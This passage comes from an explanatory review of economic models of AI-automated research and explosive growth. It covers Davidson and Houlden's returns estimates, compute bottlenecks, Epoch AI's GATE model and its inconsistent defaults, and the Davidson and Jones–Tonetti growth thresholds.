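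All of these steps involve judgement, and several change r by more than the gap between the final estimate and 1. Davidson and Houlden allow for this by giving r a log-uniform distribution from 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three either side of 1.2. About 58% of that distribution is above 1, so they estimate a roughly 60% chance that progress would accelerate. If the same distribution were centred on Stockfish's 0.83, the chance would be about 42%.

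### How many years of progress in one

Besides r, the amount of progress depends partly on the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research. Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in research labour. Surveys of AI researchers imply that this would make software progress 10 to 28 times as fast, and a simple model gives 15. Davidson and Houlden use a lower estimate of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, because weaker AI would already have made some of the easier improvements.

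The other input is how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. Davidson and Houlden assume that the first AI able to do all the research takes 10^28 calculations to train, compared with about 10^24 for the learning a human brain does in 30 years. This suggests room for a 10,000-fold gain to match the brain, or anywhere from a hundredfold to a million-fold given the uncertainty. They think software could then improve by another 10^4 to 10^10 times, partly because people spend little of their lives studying any one subject and evolution had to fit the brain's learning method into biological tissue. The total is 6 to 16 factors of ten, each worth about a year of recent AI progress. They call the estimate of these limits a massive remaining uncertainty, and it rests largely on guesswork.

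They ran the model many times with random draws from these ranges. In 57% of runs, AI made at least three years of progress within one year, and in 18% it made at least ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent rate from software and chips combined, although the model allows no new chips.

Their equations also show how the result depends on r. They assume that software has doubled every three months in recent years and that chips have contributed an equal amount of progress, so eight doublings of software count as one year of progress. As software nears its limit, r falls by the same amount with each doubling. The next table varies r and keeps every other input at its central value, with the limit 11 years of progress away.

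| r at the start | Months to make three years of progress | Years of progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | centuries | 1.0 |
| 0.83 (Stockfish) | 23 months | 2.3 |
| 1.2 | 7 months | 4.4 |
| 2 | 4 months | 9.5 |
| 3.6 | 3 months | 11 (the limit) |

The first year's total progress does not jump as r passes 1. Much of it comes from the initial eightfold speed-up, which would produce four years of progress in one even if the pace then stayed constant. With a starting r of 1.2, progress speeds up for only about five months before r falls below 1. At the same starting r, an initial speed-up of 2 instead of 8 cuts the first year's progress to 1.1 years, and a speed-up of 32 raises it to 6.7. The distance to the limit matters less, since raising it from 6 to 16 years of progress increases the total only from 3.4 to 5.2. But ten years of progress in one requires both a distant limit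 and an r well above 1.

The time it takes to train new models could also slow progress. If software improves faster, companies must shorten their training runs to keep up, which they can do by using part of each efficiency gain to train faster instead of training smarter systems. When Davidson and Houlden added this effect to the model, none of their probabilities changed by more than two percentage points.

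### When experiments need computing power

AI researchers learn what works by running experiments, and experiments need chips. If the stock of chips is fixed, a thousand times as many AI researchers might just wait in a longer queue. Economists describe this with a formula that combines two inputs. Let L be research labour and C the computing power for experiments, both measured relative to today:

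speed of progress = (½ · C^ρ + ½ · L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

As in Davidson's 2023 model, ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is below zero, there is a limit to how much increasing one input alone can help. Economists often quote the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), instead, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). The next table holds C at 1 and raises L to 900, the increase that Davidson and Houlden consider.

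| ρ | σ | Speed with 900 times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30 | no ceiling |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 17 | about 1,000 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5 | 6 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| far below zero | near 0 | 1 | 1 |

Once effective research effort reaches a ceiling, ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows whatever the value of r. In their article on broad automation, Erdil and Barnett took a σ of 0.7 from a study of US manufacturing and concluded that self-improvement would fizzle out before software became ten times as efficient. Davidson and Houlden's model assumes that σ is 1, so it has no ceiling.

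Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of σ for AI research itself. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They infer σ from how companies respond to prices. When researchers' pay rises relative to the price of computing, a company buys more computing per researcher, and the increase is larger if it can easily replace researchers with computing.

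Whitfill and Wu fitted two versions. The baseline counts all the computing power a company uses for research equally. In this version, they found that labour and computing replace each other easily, so a shortage of chips need not stop the acceleration. The other version accounts for the growing size of the most advanced models, which means each experiment at that scale needs more computing power. Here they found a σ of about zero, so extra researchers are nearly useless without extra computing. Data from the same companies and years therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest models. Whitfill and Wu also warn that their measures of research computing and pay are limited.

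Davidson had answered the objection about large experiments a few months earlier, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can now run fewer experiments of nearly that size than it could ten years ago. He argues that progress in algorithms should have slowed if such experiments were essential, and it hasn't. Small experiments can also be informative. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power.

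Davidson also doubts that estimates of ρ from factories apply to AI research. They come from cases where the amount of labour per machine varied by about a factor of two, while automated research would multiply labour by thousands or more. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter. Eight AI researchers in a survey guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if every colleague were as good as the best. A ρ of −0.4 would mean that even unlimited superhuman researchers could make progress only six times as fast. Davidson finds this implausible because they could design better experiments, find mistakes before running an experiment and stop uninformative experiments early.

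Davidson chooses a ρ between −0.2 and 0 and expects the shortage of computing power to matter little until AI labour is about 100,000 times today's human labour. The shortage seems to matter sooner, because the two ends of his range already give results in the table that differ by a factor of three at 900 times the labour. He estimates a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute rises 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

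He also argues that better algorithms let experiments use less computing power, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. This would help the feedback loop, but it must have helped human researchers too, so part of past progress came from the extra experiments. In the image recognition data, efficiency grew at about 92% a year and the number of researchers at about 64%. Suppose that computing power for experiments grew fourfold a year, as it did for notable AI systems, and that labour and experiments contribute equally. Then r for labour alone is about 0.45. If more efficient algorithms multiplied the number of experiments both in the past and in the loop, the figure to compare with 1 is about 0.63. Both are too low for acceleration. The original estimate of 1.4 holds only if the number of useful experiments did not grow, which would be the case if only the largest experiments counted.

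Davidson and Houlden lean towards that last view, so they lower r only from 4 to 3 to account for the lack of new computing power. But if only the largest experiments matter, Whitfill and Wu's second version applies, and in that version extra AI researchers add almost nothing. Davidson can avoid this conclusion by rejecting their estimate of σ, or by arguing that AI researchers would find ways to rely on smaller experiments than people have. Epoch AI is more cautious and does not consider the evidence for a software-only acceleration strong. It points out that hardware and software have improved at similar rates, perhaps because new hardware lets researchers try more complex algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues add that companies could run short of computing power for training.

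### Measuring the speed of automation instead

All these models treat research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that no number of first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of computing on the tasks it can perform. Capability is the share of research tasks it can perform at all, or the automation share f.

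Progress accelerates only if AI becomes both more efficient and more capable. If it only becomes more efficient, it does its existing tasks with less and less computing while people slow down the rest. If it only becomes more capable, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks. The limit that people impose is the one in Davidson's 2023 model, and it rises as the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. Tadepalli sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, at 0.61, so the limit rises about sixfold each time that share halves. Progress can therefore accelerate without AI ever automating every task, as long as the human share shrinks fast enough.

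Efficiency and capability progress each have their own r, and progress keeps accelerating only if both are above 1. The efficiency r is how many times AI labour on a fixed set of tasks doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The capability r is how many times the human limit doubles for the same increase in effort.

To estimate the capability r, Tadepalli uses the same METR task lengths as the AI Futures Project, which have doubled every four to seven months. Tadepalli converts these lengths into a share of tasks by assuming that among long tasks, the share exceeding a given length falls by a fixed proportion whenever that length doubles. Each doubling of the length AI can handle then removes a fixed proportion of the tasks left to people.

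| | Central estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Capability r | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |
| Efficiency r | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Progress keeps accelerating in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Efficiency is lower than automation in 80% of them, so faster automation usually wouldn't change the outcome. Published estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of ten. Acceleration lasts in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing how fast efficiency improves would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

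Davidson and Houlden doubled r because smarter AI is worth more than extra copies, but in Tadepalli's model extra capability can't make up for a lack of efficiency. Without that doubling, their other adjustments bring r to about 0.6 instead of 1.2. Tadepalli's 1.07 for efficiency is higher, but the model behind it covers only the computing power that runs AI researchers, not the computing power needed for experiments and training. The 49% therefore doesn't account for the shortage that Whitfill and Wu studied.

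## Epoch AI's GATE model of AI and the economy

Most models of self-improving software hold the stock of chips fixed and leave out the economy that would pay for more of them. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, includes that economy. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, runs the model on a website where anyone can change the inputs. At the default settings, world output grows by 23% in 2027, against a recent average of about 3% a year. Potlogea and Ho, who both worked on the model, call that figure extremely unlikely in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025).

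### Three modules and a planner

The compute module turns money into effective compute. Society can buy more chips, pay for research that makes new chips better, or pay for research on AI software. Better software improves every existing chip at once, while a better chip design helps only the chips that people buy afterwards. Chips wear out at 30% a year. Adding as much computing power in one year as already exists costs ten times as much as buying the same chips without the rush.

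The automation module turns effective compute into AI workers. AI starts out doing 10% of the economy's tasks. It can do more once effective training compute passes about 10^30.6 calculations, and each further tenfold rise adds about 15 percentage points. Full automation comes at 10^36.5, a rough central estimate from the *Bio Anchors* report, which was also the basis for Davidson's slightly lower 10^36. Harder tasks take more compute to run. Replacing one person takes 10^15 calculations a year on the easiest task and 10^24 (about a million dollars' worth of chips at 2025 prices) on the hardest.

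In the production module, people and AI workers together supply labour, T, which combines with ordinary capital, K:

Y = A · T^0.65 · K^0.35

In GATE, a single imaginary planner makes every decision, aiming to maximize the lifetime satisfaction of an average household. Each year the planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, chip research and software research, and divides computing power between training AI and running it. By default, the planner knows in advance that AI will eventually do every task.

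GATE holds total factor productivity, A, constant. Research in the model improves only chips and AI software, so GATE does not use the economy-wide estimate of r, 0.32. Growth comes from the rising number of AI workers and the capital they work with.

The omission has a mathematical reason. Land has no share in production by default, so under full automation any r above zero would make growth hyperbolic, as in Davidson's 2021 report. The planner would then be comparing plans that all lead to infinite consumption. Because of the omission, AI in GATE never invents a medicine or a better way to run a factory. Potlogea and Ho expect that including such progress would make growth even faster.

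### From research workers to research budgets

GATE uses the idea production function for chips and for software separately, with spending in place of researchers. For chips it is

growth rate of H = θ · I^λ · H^(−β)

H is the number of calculations that a dollar of hardware performs in a year, and I is yearly spending on chip research. Epoch AI multiplies the Stockfish estimate of λ, about 0.4, by 0.35 to get 0.14. The 0.35 means that a 1% rise in research budgets increases research labour by only 0.35%, because some of the extra money goes into higher pay for scarce researchers. A tenfold budget would hire 2.2 times as much labour. Epoch AI cites no source for the 0.35.

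The model's technical paper gets β by dividing 0.4, the figure before conversion, by an estimate of r. For chips that estimate is Davidson's 5.2, which gives a β of 0.0769. For software it is 1.25, a typical value from Erdil and colleagues' five fields, which gives a β of 0.32. The return to a dollar of research is then

chips: 0.14 ÷ 0.0769 = 1.8

software: 0.14 ÷ 0.32 = 0.44

The conversion makes sense for software, since Erdil and colleagues mostly counted researchers, but for chips it counts the same effect twice. According to the model's documentation, Davidson divided growth in calculations per dollar by growth in research spending, so 5.2 is already a return per dollar. A return of 1.8 doesn't fit the historical data it came from. At that return, spending growth of 5.4% a year would have improved chips by about 10% a year, but graphics processors improved by 28%.

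The documentation lists returns of 5.2 and 1.25 beside a λ of 0.14, as if they all belonged to the same equation. If they did, β would be 0.027 for chips and 0.112 for software, about a third of the values in the technical paper. Anyone who wants to reproduce GATE's results has to find out which β values the program uses. There are other mismatches too.

| Input | One printed default | Another printed default |
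|---|---|---|
| λ for software | 0.14 | 0.0625, outside its own stated range |
| Highest possible software efficiency | 10,000 times today's | 100,000 times today's |
| Yearly spending on software research at the start | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| Share of the remaining gap in training compute over which automation happens | 55% | 52% |

The 0.0625 looks like a simple swap, since it is the lower end of the range for chips. The others are small compared with the factor of three in β.

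### When the researchers are AI

The 0.35 reflects a labour market in which good researchers are rare and take years to train. If AI does the research, a company would spend a larger budget on computing power instead. At GATE's starting rates, with chips improving by 27.5% a year and software by 70%, a dollar buys more than twice as much effective compute each year as the year before. A constant budget would pay for a research workforce that more than doubles every year, but GATE's equations treat a constant budget as constant research effort.

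So the conversion fails because a 1% bigger budget would buy more than 0.35% extra labour, and the same budget would buy more labour over time. Setting the conversion to 1 restores the software return to 1.25. Epoch AI allows for this at the top of its range, where λ is 1, but the equations don't include the falling price of AI research labour.

There are two reasons to use a conversion below 1 for the first few years of an AI boom. Chips are scarce in the short run, so a sudden rush to buy them would push up their price, much as a rush to hire pushes up pay. And if research needs computing power for experiments, extra AI researchers are worth less than their number suggests. These reasons don't justify the particular value of 0.35, which came from human pay and which GATE keeps fixed for decades.

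This is also why a software intelligence explosion in the usual sense can't happen in GATE. Better software speeds up research only by making the economy richer, which gives the planner more to spend. Potlogea and Ho point out that software could improve a hundredfold or more within a year only if the whole economy grew by about 1,000% at the same time.

### Limits on chips and software

GATE caps chips at 100,000 times their 2025 efficiency and software at 10,000 times. Growth in efficiency slows steadily, because the model multiplies it by the share of the distance left to the cap, measured in factors of ten. When software is 100 times as efficient as in 2025, it has covered two of its four factors of ten, so its growth is half of what the equation above would give.

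The limit works like a second β. A 1% improvement in chips cuts the growth rate by 0.077% because the next improvement is harder to find, and by another 0.087% because less distance to the limit remains. At the start, the limit therefore slows chip progress more than the difficulty of finding ideas does. Dividing λ by the sum of the two effects gives the r that actually applies in the model.

| | r without a limit | r at the start | r halfway to the limit |
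|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, technical paper | 1.8 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Chips, online documentation | 5.2 | 1.2 | 0.70 |
| Software, technical paper | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Software, online documentation | 1.25 | 0.63 | 0.43 |

The two stated values for chips differ by almost a factor of three, but they are nearly the same by the halfway point. A stated software r of 1.25 would be enough for acceleration on its own, but the effective r is below 1 from the first day.

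Over ten years the effect is large. Suppose the planner raises software research from $5 billion to $500 billion a year and keeps it there. With a λ of 0.14, that makes progress only 1.9 times as fast at first. Solving GATE's software equation for the following decade gives these improvements:

| Limit on software | r = 0.44 | r = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 times today's efficiency | 25 times | 37 times |
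| 10,000 times | 75 times | 315 times |
| 100 million times | 115 times | 970 times |
| No limit | 180 times | 3,500 times |

The first and third rows use the two ends of the technical paper's range for the limit. The choice of r hardly matters with a low limit but changes the result almost twentyfold without one. Estimating the limit well therefore matters more than refining r.

The limits are also guesses. For software, the technical paper considers an argument about the smallest network that could recognise images and a comparison with the human brain, which suggest room for a ten-billion-fold and a trillionfold gain respectively. It then settles on a 10,000-fold gain, roughly equal to the progress made since 2014. Davidson and Houlden allow for six to sixteen factors of ten, so GATE's default of four is well below their lowest figure, even though they count from the later date when AI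 takes over the research.

The technical paper derives the limit for chips from physics by estimating the most calculations a processor could ever do per unit of energy. It then assumes electricity at a tenth of today's price and spreads the result over ten years of use. The paper uses its energy estimate for low-precision 4-bit arithmetic, which is about sixteen times higher than its estimate for 16-bit arithmetic. Using the 16-bit estimate would lower the limit from 100,000 times to about 10,000 times.

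### Why growth takes off so early

Epoch AI reports that the planner immediately puts about 20% of world output into AI, and that growth during automation is 2 to 20 times its historical average. Potlogea and Ho put the optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion. Growth passes 20% a year when AI can do about 30% of tasks, and 30% a year when it can do somewhere between 50% and 70%.

In GATE, research on chips and algorithms contributes little to the early growth in effective training compute. The largest training run at the beginning of 2025 uses 5 × 10^25 calculations, while the world's AI chips can do about 10^28 in a year. A planner who uses all of them for one run can make it 200 times as large within a year. GATE also lets AI make up for a smaller training run by thinking longer, which can multiply effective training compute by up to about 300. Together these bring it to 10^30.5,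 just short of the point at which automation begins to spread.

No real company could commit every AI chip in the world to a single project. Potlogea and Ho ask why investors were not spending $25 trillion in 2025 if it would pay so well, and they don't settle on an answer. They mention regulation, fear of heavy taxes and doubts about robots, but they also think investment might really be too low. The model's transition begins with a fifth or more of world output moving into AI in 2025. That didn't happen, so the growth the model derives for the following years depends on investment that wasn't made.

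Epoch AI calls GATE's predictions "conditional forecasts" that depend on the assumptions and inputs, and says they are not its own expectations. It considers the model useful mainly for showing the general pattern of AI automation, not for predicting dates. It also warns that the program sometimes fails to find the best plan for the economy, in which case the curves reflect a numerical error. It suggests changing the inputs slightly to check whether an odd result persists.

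### How the results respond to the inputs

According to Epoch AI, four inputs matter most: the training compute needed for full automation, the range over which automation spreads, the returns to chip research, and the returns to software research. This is a judgement from experience with the model, and the documentation still describes a proper sensitivity analysis as a future project. Epoch AI says that with modest research returns the economy can still build enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

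The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin tried the website for *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of the Empiricrafting podcast. When they reduced the range over which automation spreads from 55% of the gap to 40% of it, the surge moved from 2027 to 2028. When Benzell chose the most pessimistic inputs the website would accept, growth still reached 10% in 2030. He objected that such a model should allow for a future without a takeoff.

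The effect of ρ, which sets how easily tasks substitute for one another, is easier to check by hand. Suppose AI does half of all tasks at almost no cost and people move to the other half. With capital unchanged, output can rise at most 3.1-fold at GATE's default ρ of −0.65. At the ends of the permitted range, −0.2 and −5, the ceiling is 15-fold and 1.7-fold. The choice of ρ therefore greatly changes how much partial automation can raise output. But even a 1.7-fold rise within five years is growth of 11% a year, which fits Potlogea and Ho's finding that growth usually still accelerates greatly with much tighter bottlenecks.

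Potlogea and Ho also tested three optional features that slow growth in the model. In the first, people cannot change jobs, which lowers the 3.1-fold ceiling to 2-fold. In the second, investors put a 50% chance on AI never doing more than 30% of tasks. In the third, the planner undervalues research, as a company does when competitors copy its discoveries. With all three on, growth is 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it still becomes explosive around full automation.

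Undervaluing research barely changed investment in 2025, probably partly because of the choice of λ. If the planner believes that only a tenth of research spending has any effect, a λ of 0.14 makes research look 28% less productive, since 0.1^0.14 is 0.72. A λ of 0.4 would make it look 60% less productive. The undervaluing also doesn't apply to chips, which take up most of the AI budget. Doubt about automation had more effect, and the two together cut initial AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%.

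Nobody has published a comparable test of the cost of expanding the chip supply quickly. The technical paper sets this cost by judgement, citing the roughly two years it takes to build a chip factory and the need for specialised equipment. If expansion were cheaper, the planner could rely more on buying chips and less on research, and r would matter less.

### What the reviewers made of it

Two outside reviewers commented on GATE before its release. One of them, the economist Ben Golub, gave his strongest praise to the model's treatment of technology, in comments that Epoch AI published. He had not seen another economic model separate software progress, which improves all existing chips, from hardware progress, which improves only new ones, and he thinks the difference is central to investment decisions. He also liked the model's serious treatment of physical limits and human bottlenecks.

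His main criticism is that GATE keeps ρ fixed. AI that starts by doing routine work for experts may end up managing or replacing them, and he suspects that many of the model's conclusions would be different if ρ changed. He also asked what would happen if software's steady doubling turned out to be the early part of an S-shaped curve. GATE's limit already bends the curve this way, so his question is where that limit lies.

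Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought GATE was too conservative. He couldn't tell how the model handled the questions he considered most important about takeoff, including how much AI speeds up research as it becomes more capable, and whether very advanced AI could build chip factories faster. As far as he could see, GATE made "fatal assumptions" that amounted to ignoring AI that is faster or better than people. The 95th-percentile scenario he ran on the website was much less aggressive than his median expectation. He spent about three hours on the review and skimmed parts of the paper, but his point about research is correct, because money is the only input to GATE's research equations.

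Benzell and Fradkin had the opposite reaction to the same model, and put the chance of 20% growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Their doubts were mostly about the physical economy. Much of the world's work is manual, and replacing it would require building robots, whereas GATE assumes computing power is enough. Benzell also wanted to set the saving rate directly. In GATE it follows from the planner's preferences, so to model lower investment, a user has to change how much people value the future. He considers actual investment a political choice, since governments can run deficits or launch a crash programme.

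## The 2026 model linking software, hardware and general research

GATE lets research improve chips and AI software but holds the rest of the economy's technology constant. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also models research on technology in general. Each of the three kinds of research has its own r. The paper uses the economy-wide estimate of 0.32 only for general research, and sector estimates for software and chips. All three values enter the same formula, so readers can work out how much each one matters.

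The four authors use "explosive" to mean hyperbolic growth. They start from plans announced by companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI to have AI models help develop the next ones. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues trace the idea to the mathematician Irving J. Good in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, an article for general readers. Good wrote in 1966 about machines designing better machines.

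### From one kind of research to three

AI labour is the amount of work that AI systems can do. Like effective compute in Davidson's 2023 model, it rises with software efficiency, calculations per dollar and spending on chips, and its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates.

Suppose first that the stock of chips is fixed and AI does a share f_S of software research. Each 1% rise in AI labour then leads to a further rise of f_S · r_S per cent, and growth speeds up if that product is above 1. When AI does all the software research, f_S is 1 and the condition becomes Eth and Davidson's r > 1.

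Now let AI also do a share f_H of chip research. The extra 1% of AI labour makes chips f_H · r_H per cent better, so the same budget buys that much more computing power. The two effects add together, and growth speeds up if

f_S · r_S + f_H · r_H > 1

Software and chip research can together produce accelerating growth even if neither could alone. If 1% more AI labour yields a 0.6% gain from software research and a 0.5% gain from chip research, growth from either one alone would fade, but with both it would accelerate.

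The last step adds the economy that pays for the chips. AI does a share f_Y of the work in producing goods and services, and a share f_A of general research, which raises TFP. Human work and its AI substitutes together earn a share 1 − α of output, which Davidson and colleagues put at 0.6. One per cent more AI labour therefore raises output directly by 0.6 · f_Y per cent. But higher output also pays for more machines and buildings, which raise output again, and this multiplies the first gain by 1/0.6. The two factors of 0.6 cancel, leaving f_Y. General research raises TFP by f_A · r_A per cent, and that gain is also multiplied by 1/0.6. If chip spending is a constant share of output, it rises by the sum of the two. The full condition for hyperbolic growth is

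f_Y + f_S · r_S + f_H · r_H + f_A · r_A/(1 − α) > 1

### How much automation is enough

Davidson and colleagues use an r of about 1 for software, 5 for chips and 0.32 for general research. Their software value is within the range that Erdil and colleagues found for five kinds of software. Their chip value is close to both chip estimates in earlier models, one based on transistor counts and the other on graphics processors.

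If AI does the same share f of the work everywhere, the left side is f × (1 + 1 + 5 + 0.53), or 7.53f, which passes 1 when f is about 13%. The threshold is 17% if AI works only on software and chip research, 20% for chip research alone, and about 100% for software research alone.

In an economy at the 13% threshold, most of the feedback comes from better chips. If AI labour grows by 10%, better chips add 6.6 points to the next rise in AI labour, better software and more output from AI workers add 1.3 points each, and general research adds 0.7. Automating one percentage point of chip research adds as much to the feedback as automating five points of software research or nine points of general research.

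The table shows how each threshold changes when one estimate is varied and the labour share stays at 0.6. "Never" means that growth does not become hyperbolic even if AI does all of that work.

| Estimates of r | AI works everywhere | Software and chip research only | Chip research only | Software research only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software 1, chips 5, general 0.32 | 13% | 17% | 20% | 100% |
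| General doubled to 0.64 | 12% | 17% | 20% | 100% |
| General research yields nothing | 14% | 17% | 20% | 100% |
| Software halved to 0.5 | 14% | 18% | 20% | never |
| Software doubled to 2 | 12% | 14% | 20% | 50% |
| Chips halved to 2.5 | 20% | 29% | 40% | 100% |
| Chips cut to 1 | 28% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.32 for all three | 46% | never | never | never |

The low thresholds depend mainly on the estimate for chips. Doubling the economy-wide estimate of 0.32, or setting it to zero, would move the 13% threshold by about one percentage point. So the long dispute over whether 0.32 is too low, because of less able recruits or badly measured TFP, hardly matters to this result. It matters a great deal if 0.32 is also used for chips and software, because then even fully automating AI research and chip research would not be enough for explosive growth.

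The chip estimate from transistor counts in Bloom and colleagues' data suits this model better than the one from the industry's TFP. The feedback depends on how many AI workers a dollar of chips can run, which depends on how many calculations the chips can do. The formula already accounts for the economic value of those workers through the shares f, so using the TFP estimate would discount the value of computing power twice.

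A more serious doubt is whether an r measured over the past half-century will last. Davidson's 2023 estimates of r for chips fell over time, and in GATE the r for chips is 0.56 to 0.70 once they are halfway to their limit. With an r of 0.6, AI would have to do about 32% of all work, so an economy that passed the 13% threshold early could fall below the higher threshold as chips improved.

The condition also doesn't show when growth would accelerate, because it compares long-run responses, and chips respond more slowly than software. Two economies could pass the threshold by the same margin but accelerate at very different speeds if the feedback came from software in one and from chips in the other.

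Laboratories and equipment, which make up 30% of the input to chip research in Davidson's 2023 model, also complicate the 20% figure. If they did not grow, AI would have to do about 29% of the thinking in chip research to supply 20% of the total input.

### The six-year simulation

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. In it, AI does all software research and 5% of the work everywhere else, and the model's output becomes infinite (a singularity) within six years.

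Software makes the largest contribution here, as chips did in the table. Software research contributes 1 to the sum, chip research 0.25, goods production 0.05 and general research 0.03, for a total of 1.33. The 5% of other work matters because software alone is at the threshold. With an r of exactly 1 and fixed chips, software would improve at a steady rate, and any growth in computing power that AI helps bring about would make it accelerate.

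| Estimates of r, with all of software research and 5% of other work automated | Sum | Hyperbolic? |
|---|---|---|
| Software 1, chips 5, general 0.32 | 1.33 | yes |
| General doubled to 0.64 | 1.35 | yes |
| Chips cut to 1 | 1.13 | yes |
| Software 0.83 (Stockfish) | 1.16 | yes |
| Software 0.5 | 0.83 | no |
| 0.32 for all three | 0.41 | no |

The software r has to be at least 0.67, which is a weaker requirement than r > 1. The Stockfish estimate meets it. The requirement is still demanding because software estimates are so uncertain, and Davidson and Houlden allowed for values from 0.4 to 3.6.

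The result could also fail if software research depends on experiments. Suppose experiments make up half of the input to software research, and their number rises with computing power but not with better software. When the world's computing power grows by 1%, software then becomes 2% more efficient and AI labour grows by 3%. At 5% automation elsewhere, that 3% growth in AI labour leads to another 0.98% growth in computing power, just short of the 1% needed to keep growth from fading. If better algorithms let researchers run smaller experiments, as Davidson argued in 2025, the original sum of 1.33 still applies.

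The six-year estimate also depends on investment rates of 41% and 25%, which Davidson and colleagues call unrealistic. Lower constant rates would delay the singularity but not prevent it, because the condition for a singularity contains only growth rates. The threshold is therefore a more robust finding than the date. The paper's Appendix C covers a slower path. The simulation also starts with software research already fully automated, so the six years exclude the time needed to reach that point.

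### When some tasks hold up the rest

The simple condition treats each f as a constant, which is right if tasks substitute for one another moderately well, with an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 1. If σ is lower, the formula should use AI's share of the value of the work, meaning what firms would pay for AI's part compared with people's part, rather than its share of tasks. AI's share of the value shrinks as AI labour becomes plentiful, because the tasks that only people can do become relatively scarce.

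Davidson's 2023 model uses a ρ of −0.5, which is equivalent to a σ of two-thirds. Suppose AI does half of all tasks and accounts for half of the value. With that σ, if AI labour then grows a hundredfold and people keep the other half of the tasks, AI's share of the value falls to 9%. With the estimates above, this takes the economy from far above the 13% threshold to below it.

More automation can raise AI's share of the value again. To keep half of the value after that hundredfold rise, AI would have to do 82% of tasks instead of 50%. Davidson and colleagues find more generally that bottlenecks do not stop hyperbolic growth if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Once AI does most tasks, the human share of tasks has to halve roughly every time AI labour grows eightfold to keep AI's share of the value constant at a σ of two-thirds. At a σ of 0.3, it has to halve every time AI labour grows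 2.7-fold.

The condition also leaves out the limits on dividing up research that Trammell describes in Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*.

### Jones and Tonetti's weak links

Charles Jones, who co-wrote the paper behind the 0.32 estimate, expects a much slower acceleration. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use almost the same r as Davidson and colleagues use for general research. They set λ to 1 and φ to −2, which in their equation gives a β of 3 and an r of one third. Their σ is 0.3, so tasks are poor substitutes for one another, and they call the tasks that hold back output "weak links".

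They first ask how much automation contributed to past growth. In their model, either people or machines do each task, and a firm switches to machines once that becomes cheaper. Since the two cost the same at the moment of the switch, the gain comes only afterwards, as machines improve at the task much faster than people would have.

To measure how many tasks had switched, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and judge whether machines did them in each year. By this count, machines did 33% of tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Machines improved at their tasks about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the economy would have lost 87% of its TFP growth since then.

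They describe this measurement as "heroic", and the results are sensitive to it. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the gap between machines and people could be as small as 0.1 points a year. Still, machines now do about four-fifths of the tasks while capital receives only 42% of income, which supports the point about value shares.

Their simplest forecast is for perfect automation of one part of the economy. If an industry accounts for a share s of GDP and its work becomes infinitely productive, output rises by a factor of

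(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2% at a σ of 0.5 and by less than 1% at a σ of 0.3. Jones and Tonetti put all cognitive work at a third of GDP. Unlimited free cognitive work would then raise output by 19% at a σ of 0.3 and more than triple it at a σ of 0.75.

The formula holds the rest of the economy fixed. If the people and machines that used to do the automated work moved to the remaining tasks and did them equally well, the 19% gain would become about 78%. Most office workers would be worse at nursing or wiring houses, so the true gain is somewhere in between. The static figures also leave out research, which Davidson and colleagues study and where cheap cognitive work would keep adding to growth.

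### What their simulations show

Jones and Tonetti then let automation speed up research in a full model of the economy. Research uses some of the economy's output, so automating the production of goods automates research too. New ideas make machines more productive, so they take over more tasks.

In the first version, machines keep improving at the rate typical of the whole private business sector. Growth in income per person starts at 2% a year and reaches only 2.5% by 2075. By 2060 incomes are 13% higher than they would be at constant growth. In the second version, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% in 2030 and approaches 10% in 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060.

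If people must always do 3% of the tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people themselves improve. Jones and Tonetti suggest looking after a patient with dementia and running a kindergarten class as tasks that machines may not take over for decades. Even perfect automation of 95% of tasks would raise output only about 3.6-fold in their formula. But in the first version, the path with permanent human tasks is indistinguishable from the path with full automation for 75 years, so data from the next few decades could not show which path the economy is on.

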